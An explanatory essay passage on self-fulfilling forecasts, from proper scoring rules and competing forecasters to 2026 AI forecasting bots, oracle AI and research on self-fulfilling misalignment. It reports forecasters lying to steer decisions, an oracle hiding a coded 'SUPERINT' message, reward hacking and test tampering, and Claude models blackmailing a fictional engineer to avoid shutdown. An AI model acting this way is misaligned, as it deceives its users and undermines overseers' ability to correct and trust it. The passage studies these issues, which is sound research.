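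Conditional forecasts can also leave readers to solve the problem the forecaster avoided. In the crop market from Grunberg and Modigliani's proof, an economist could announce that a harvest of 35,000 sacks will sell for $32.50 and one of 40,000 for $30. Both statements are correct whatever growers do after reading them. But a grower deciding how much to sow needs to know how much the others will sow, so growers still have to find the fixed point themselves.

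### Lying about the option nobody takes

Even if a correct conditional forecast exists, a proper scoring rule may not reward it, because the employer can only check the forecast for the response that actually happens. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Suppose a hospital can use drug A, which cures 50 per cent of patients, or drug B, which cures 25 per cent. A forecaster predicts the cure rate of each, and the hospital uses the drug with the higher prediction.

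If the forecaster is honest, the hospital uses drug A, and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster says that drug A cures only 20 per cent of patients, but is honest about drug B, the hospital uses drug B. The expected score rises to about −0.19, because outcomes are easier to predict when the chance of a cure is 25 per cent than when it is 50 per cent. The forecast for drug B turns out to be accurate, and nobody tests the lie about drug A because the hospital doesn't use that drug.

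The forecast that gets tested can also be wrong. Boeken describes a different rule for choosing between two options with these probabilities. Under this rule, accurate forecasts lead to the less predictable option, and forecasts of 40 per cent for both lead to the more predictable one. The false forecasts score −0.21, better than the −0.25 for accurate ones, although the forecast for the chosen option is 15 percentage points too high.

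Boeken and colleagues prove a more general result. If the employer knows nothing about how forecasts affect the choice, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee accurate conditional forecasts if it makes some events easier to score well on than others. According to Hudson, Othman and Sandholm had already found that a decision maker who always picks the best-looking option can't ensure honest forecasts with any rule that treats all outcomes alike.

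A decision maker can avoid that result by paying the forecaster more for good outcomes. If the hospital pays $1 for every cured patient, an honest forecaster earns an average of 50 cents per patient, and one who lies about drug A earns 25 cents. The hospital can add a bonus for accuracy, as long as the bonus is too small to offset what the forecaster loses when the hospital chooses the worse drug. This works for a hospital that cares only about cures, but Hudson objects that people often can't specify everything they care about.

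Boeken and colleagues also suggest paying for accuracy after subtracting the part of the score that comes from the event's uncertainty. The hospital can estimate that part from the results if it treats many patients after the same forecast, with at least two for each drug it might use. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards drug B. The same method would make 20 per cent the rating agency's best report if many similar borrowers received the same rating. The method can't work for a single election. It also pays equally for every correct forecast, so the forecaster has no reason to choose a good one or to be honest about a drug the hospital never uses.

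In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed having decision makers sometimes choose at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested. If the hospital uses drug B for only 1 patient in 100, it can multiply the forecaster's score for that patient by 100 to preserve the incentive to report honestly. Some patients then receive a drug the hospital believes is worse, and the less often it tests that drug, the more cases it needs to learn anything from the scores.

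### Competing forecasters

Competition can weaken the incentive to influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a prediction market where each trader has little weight, the market's forecast settles close to a fixed point, because no single trader can move the price enough to make influencing the outcome worthwhile.

Hudson's method needs only two forecasters, even if both are influential. Each receives their own accuracy score minus the other's. If they predict p₁ and p₂ for the option that the employer takes, and the true chance is q, the first forecaster's expected quadratic score is

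(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The uncertainty term cancels out because it is the same for both forecasters. Each can gain only by being closer to the truth than the other, not by making the event easier to predict.

Suppose both forecasters tell the hospital that drug A cures 20 per cent of patients and drug B cures 25 per cent. For each drug, the hospital believes the more favourable prediction. If one forecaster instead tells the truth about drug A, the hospital will switch to it, and that forecaster's expected score will rise from zero to 0.09 at the other's expense. Exaggeration doesn't last either. If both claim that drug B cures 60 per cent, one can gain about 0.12 by correcting the figure to 25 while the hospital still believes the other.

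Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing their predictions, the hospital uses the better drug and both predictions for it are accurate. To avoid ignoring one forecaster's advice, the hospital can average the two predictions instead. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition achieves the result, so Hudson thinks incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

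The list of options must also be detailed enough. A forecaster who predicts how much a diner will enjoy each restaurant can still influence which dish the diner orders. A list of every dish at every restaurant would be long, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can search it by repeatedly splitting it in half and choosing one half, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster who knew more than its rival about certain drugs could gain by steering the hospital towards them, since the score rewards being better informed. A reader of *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* asked whether competing forecasters might try to make the world less predictable, and was told that the rules prevent this as well. The formula supports that reply when both forecasters are equally well informed. Two forecasters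 with the same owner would have no incentive at all, because their scores always add to zero.

Hudson tested competitive scoring on small neural networks. A simulated decision maker used a network's predictions to choose among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. During training, the networks could adjust to how their predictions affected the choice, so they could raise their scores by steering it. Networks trained on the ordinary logarithmic score became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy across all actions kept rising, and the decision maker did better.

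In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network removed more of the steering, and removed it faster, than training in which predictions had no effect on the choice. Hudson suggests that the small differences help because the more accurate prediction gains if the decision maker takes the action on which the two differ.

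## AI systems whose predictions are published

Hudson's networks forecast made-up outcomes for a simulated decision maker. By late 2026, AI systems were publicly forecasting political events, armed conflicts and share prices about as accurately as the best human forecasters.

### Forecasting bots in 2026

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), an AI superforecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process.

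The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with people on ForecastBench, a set of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave an average squared error of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

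The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute agrees that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

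The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same current questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading another Metaculus contest on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

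Some of these systems also bet. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A bet publishes a forecast indirectly by moving a market price that other people read.

Bots also read these prices, and ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price with each market question. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably done better. A trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench chooses the questions its forecasters answer, so this result doesn't contradict the founder's story. But it does suggest that much of a bot's accuracy can come from forecasts that people and other bots have already published.

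ForecastBench and Metaculus compare each forecast with what happened. A bot whose forecast helped cause an event would get the same score as a bot that only predicted it. The founder's profits don't distinguish the two cases either.

### When the readers are AI agents too

The 1954 proofs apply only when readers' reaction changes without jumps as the forecast changes. To calculate the correct forecast, a forecaster also has to know how readers will react. The reactions of AI readers could be easier to learn but also more likely to jump.

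Suppose a thousand wheat growers leave their planting decisions to AI agents built on the same model. The economist can run that model too, show it one possible forecast after another, and add up how much wheat the agents would plant. The halving method, which took ten harvests to get within 5 cents of a correct forecast, would take ten computer runs. The economist would still need to know what each grower had told their agent. If the agents could also run the economist's program, a hostile agent, like Scriven's contrary chooser, could work out the forecast before publication.

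Without that access, the forecaster has to learn from experience, which is quick only for a service that answers thousands of similar questions a day.

Shared software also makes it more likely that many readers will change their decisions at the same forecast. If 500 of the thousand growers used agents that all switched crops at a forecast of $6, the price could jump by $2 at that point, and the best possible forecast could be off by $1. Agents that took each grower's soil and debts into account would again switch at different forecasts.

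Faster reactions also make trial and error fail sooner when the reaction is too strong. Suppose a service forecasts a share price every minute, using the latest price as its next forecast, and trading agents respond at once. If the reaction has a slope of −1.5, an initial error of one cent grows to 58 cents within ten minutes. With growers, who respond once a year, this would take ten years, and somebody would probably notice the error before then.

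Grunberg and Modigliani doubted that readers who want a forecast to fail were important in practice, but prediction markets can give people a financial reason to want that. Suppose a trusted AI system gives a 90 per cent chance that a company will release a product in March, and the market price follows. A contract that pays $1 if the company misses the date then costs about 10 cents, so a manager who buys it and delays the release gains about 90 cents per contract. With a 50 per cent forecast, the gain would be about 50 cents. The more confident the published forecast, the more an insider can earn by making it false, although other traders will sell only a limited number of contracts at that price.

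A firm that trades contracts on an event and publishes forecasts of it can profit from a false forecast even if the forecast doesn't affect the event. It could buy contracts at 40 cents, publish a probability of 70 per cent, and sell once readers have pushed the price to 55 cents.

### Armstrong's perverse donor

An oracle AI only answers questions or makes predictions. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI in this form, because a system that can't act in other ways seems easier to control. Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who developed the idea, argued that an oracle could still do great harm by publishing correct forecasts.

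Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction, down to a minimum of zero. The only correct prediction is zero, so a charity that predicts correctly gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to the maximum, the only correct prediction is £2 million.

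Neither result depends on the size of the original cheque, or on whether the donor adds or subtracts a pound or a penny. Accepting a nearly correct prediction doesn't help, because every prediction from zero to £2 million is within £1 of what the donor then gives. Armstrong concludes that a correct public forecast can be far from what would have happened without one, and as bad as the range of outcomes allows.

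Such a small push has such a large effect because the donor's reaction function has a slope of exactly 1. As in the elections used to illustrate Simon's proof, the distance between the correct forecast and what people expected grows rapidly as the slope approaches 1. With the slope of 0.14 from Rothschild and Malhotra's poll experiment, the correct forecast is about a sixth further from what people expected than the private forecast is. With a slope of 0.9 it is ten times as far away, and with 0.99 a hundred times. Armstrong's argument is therefore sound, but it applies only when people follow the forecast almost one for one over a long range. Armstrong accepts that real donors don't do this, and that in most ordinary cases the two forecasts are probably close.

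Armstrong worries more about forecasts that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner assumes disaster is coming and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the answer is £10 million, the owner looks for a project that could possibly earn that much, finds one that is unlikely to succeed and invests everything in it. In Armstrong's most extreme case, the answer is £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell "SUPERINT" when read as positions in the alphabet. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then produces exactly that profit.

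Any of these answers could be correct. To give the last one, a system would have to find it among an enormous number of possible answers, and a program that has only made routine stock market forecasts is unlikely to do that. Armstrong fears that a system rewarded for accuracy will learn gradually, first by picking the most self-confirming of the ordinary forecasts and later by exploring stranger ones.

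### Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about Predict-O-Matic, a machine that learns to predict whatever its users ask about. Its developers discuss whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. One engineer argues that the machine's answer is the same thing as the observation it expects. On this view, asking how likely the observation is given the answer is like asking how likely an event is given that it happens, so the probability is 1 whatever the machine answers.

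John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine would be safe if it had no awareness of itself. Its model of the world might include something called Predict-O-Matic with an excellent record, but only as one more object, like a stapler. It also couldn't take its own answer as given while still working it out. John_Maxwell offered $100 for an account of what could still go wrong.

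Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. A system that has to predict itself would need two copies of the same information, one to make predictions and one to describe how Predict-O-Matic makes them. Using the first copy for both jobs would be simpler, and the system would then in effect recognise itself. John_Maxwell answered that a system can imitate a process without knowing that the process is its own.

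Lukas Finnveden's objection depended on training rather than self-knowledge. If developers train the system on events that its forecasts can influence, models that happen to find fixed points will make smaller errors, so training will select them. Finnveden thought a system would probably not find fixed points if its developers trained it only on events it couldn't influence and then stopped training it.

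Demski argued that fixed points can emerge even if no part of the system searches for them. Suppose someone often asks Predict-O-Matic what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. The forecasts make this person's behaviour more regular, the system learns the regularities, and its next forecasts strengthen them. If the system learns to anticipate this process, it will forecast the end result immediately.

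A system that searches for a consistent account of the future can also reach a fixed point without any model of itself. Suppose it drafts a story of the coming year and keeps revising the least plausible parts. It has information that another AI forecaster is almost always right and that a finance minister will act on that forecaster's next prediction. The system rates a draft in which this prediction fails as implausible, so it revises the prediction. That changes what the minister does in the draft, so the system revises the outcome too, and it continues until the prediction and the outcome agree. If the system publishes the result and the minister trusts both systems, the forecast is self-fulfilling.

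This counter-reply works only if the system predicts as though highly accurate AI forecasters exist. That was a strange assumption in 2019, but a bot that searches the web in 2026 will find the Metaculus results.

### Stop-gradient training

A developer can remove the reward for steering events without removing the fixed points. Training adjusts a model in small steps using the gradient, which measures how the penalty would change if the model's output changed slightly. Developers can "stop" the gradient at any quantity, so that training treats that quantity as a constant.

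Take the rating agency from the previous section, whose correct public forecast was 20 per cent but whose best-scoring report was 5. Full training counts the report's influence on borrowers, so it leads to 5 per cent. Stop-gradient training treats the actual risk as a fixed number q. The slope of the expected quadratic penalty for publishing p is then only

2(p − q)

This is zero only if the forecast equals the actual risk, which happens at 20 per cent. The model still influences borrowers, but training no longer rewards it for doing so, and it ends up giving the correct public forecast.

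Ordinary training on recorded outcomes doesn't reward a system for influencing what it predicts, because the program treats the records as constants. If a developer instead publishes forecasts, waits for the outcomes, and reinforces the forecasts that scored best, the training will also reward forecasts for influencing the outcomes in ways that made them more accurate.

If there are several fixed points, stop-gradient training leads to one of them without comparing them. In the example of the newspaper's AI system and the bank run, a model whose forecast starts below 60 per cent ends up forecasting a 10 per cent chance of a run, and one that starts above 60 per cent ends up at 90 per cent. The developer has removed a bad incentive, but the final forecast now depends on an arbitrary starting point.

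*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post that preceded the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, defines a fixed point slightly differently, as a forecast that matches what the model believes once it has made the forecast. A model with mistaken beliefs about its readers can therefore make a forecast that is a fixed point in this sense but is still wrong.

### The counterfactual oracle

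Armstrong's own remedy is to score an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. A random device determines whether the operators publish or seal each forecast. They score only the sealed forecasts, in the usual way, once the outcomes are known.

A sealed forecast can't affect the event, so a proper scoring rule rewards the oracle for giving the private forecast. This holds even if the operators seal only a small share of the forecasts. The oracle gains nothing from how people react to the forecasts they read.

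This settles which forecast the newspaper should publish. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 15 per cent when the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle forecasts 15 per cent, readers are slightly reassured, and the actual chance falls to about 12.5 per cent. The published forecast is about 2.5 points too high, but the oracle has no incentive to announce 90 per cent.

The first drawback is lower accuracy, because a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it is usually wrong once people read it and react. This hardly matters for warnings. An oracle that predicts an asteroid will hit if nobody reads the forecast still gives engineers the information they need.

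The oracle also learns slowly if few forecasts are sealed. A newspaper that forecasts once a day and seals one forecast in a hundred would give it fewer than four scores a year. Sealing more of them would speed up learning but leave readers without a forecast more often, perhaps on the day of an emergency. The method is also slow for questions about the distant future, because the operators have to keep the forecast sealed until the outcome is known.

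Other oracles cause a subtler problem. Suppose two newspapers each use a counterfactual oracle, but seal their forecasts on different days. When the first newspaper seals its forecast, people still read the second one's, so the first oracle can earn a good score by predicting the effect of the second oracle's forecast. The second can do the same. This can lead both to a self-fulfilling forecast that neither would have reached alone. The newspapers could prevent this by sealing their forecasts on the same days, but that would require every influential forecaster to cooperate, and the Metaculus contest in the summer of 2026 alone had 274 bots.

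To avoid sealing anything, the operators could ask what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. But nobody can check this conditional forecast, because its condition never occurs. Armstrong also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of answers. This prevents coded messages like "SUPERINT" but makes forecasts coarser. If the list contains only multiples of ten, even a perfect forecaster may be 5 points off, and the newspaper's oracle could still choose between 10 and 90.

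### Predictions about AI itself

Large language models learn from internet text, which includes many predictions and stories about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that such text makes the models trained on it more likely to behave in these ways. (Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that goes against what an AI system's developers or users intend.)

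In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the hypothesis, calls it "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that the misbehaviour researchers have found closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the misbehaviour, but the writers may just have been right, or researchers may find mainly what they look for.

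The hypothesis uses the idea of a self-fulfilling forecast loosely. A novel about a murderous computer doesn't forecast anything, and a model can imitate the computer without believing the novel. Harel's definition requires belief, so this wouldn't count, but whether the model believes the text doesn't matter to a developer who wants to know how the text affects the model.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reported an early test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which Claude often does this and another in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it. In the largest model, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking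 from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5 per cent. One of the other models showed no increase after training on the first set. More realistic further training removed almost all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder effects remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to control the text about AI in each one's training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For two of the models, the researchers added about 1 per cent as much synthetic text, describing AI systems that behave badly or well in difficult situations. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. These were divided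 into two groups, and the synthetic text covered situations like those in the first group but not the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, situations covered by the synthetic text | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

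Adding stories of good behaviour had a large effect that extended to new situations, while adding stories of bad behaviour had a small effect that didn't. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories of AI villains, so this result can't show that gloomy predictions caused the bad behaviour.

Tice and colleagues then trained the models further to turn them from text predictors into assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model first trained on ordinary text. The model first trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one first trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later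 training.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about good AI behaviour, another on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning but not in safety. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, they ranked as expected, with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the first two versions mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three averages didn't differ significantly.

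For these models, reading about misbehaving AI sometimes led to better behaviour. If that holds more widely, some predictions of AI misbehaviour are self-defeating, even apart from the precautions developers take after reading them.

Anthropic gave the hypothesis its most prominent support in May 2026. In earlier tests, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text about how an AI would behave in a story. Claude also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

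Anthropic publicly blamed Claude's blackmail attempts on text that portrays AI as evil (Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*). The experiment supports a weaker claim. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* points out that the model could have learned blackmail from stories about disgruntled human employees, or that a later stage of training could have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, enough positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency. A commenter replied that the effect of the positive stories at least shows that what a model reads early in training affects what it does later. That is true, but it doesn't show that stories about evil AI were the cause. To test that, Anthropic would have to train otherwise identical models with and without those stories.

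The same critic objects that a superhuman AI wouldn't need stories to discover that power helps it reach its goals. If so, that limits what changing the training text could achieve, but the text may still affect present models.

### Filtering, adding and withholding text

Developers who take the hypothesis seriously can change their models' training data. The most direct way is to remove text, but the filter used by Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training data, and a model that can search the web may find the removed text anyway. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the problematic text. Developers can instead label stories as good or bad during training, which may let the model recognise similar unlabelled stories.

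Tice and colleagues found that adding positive text worked better than filtering, though it lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. But OpenAI's results raise doubts about how far the benefit extends. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found another limit. Training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour failed to stop it from behaving badly in other ways once it learned to hack.

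For some problems, other kinds of training may need less text. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour in similar tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent by training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Training on the constitution documents and stories took far more text and left a higher rate of blackmail, although the tests were not identical.

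Writers could also publish less. *consider keeping your threat models private* advises people to limit public discussion of AI threats that are very novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, and to share the rest. But other researchers can't check or prepare for a threat they don't know about. Withholding a familiar warning has very little benefit, since Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens to the main training data to produce their effects, and a long essay has perhaps 5,000.

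A specific, unusual text may matter more. Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because the training data included transcripts from that research. Anthropic had to take further steps to remove the behaviour. Leaving such transcripts out of the training data would have had little downside for Anthropic, and other researchers could still have read them.

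Alek Westover of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives a reason to filter out text about how developers monitor AI systems, even if the hypothesis is false. A model that wasn't trained on this text has to work out for itself how to evade monitoring, and is more likely to make a mistake that gets it caught.
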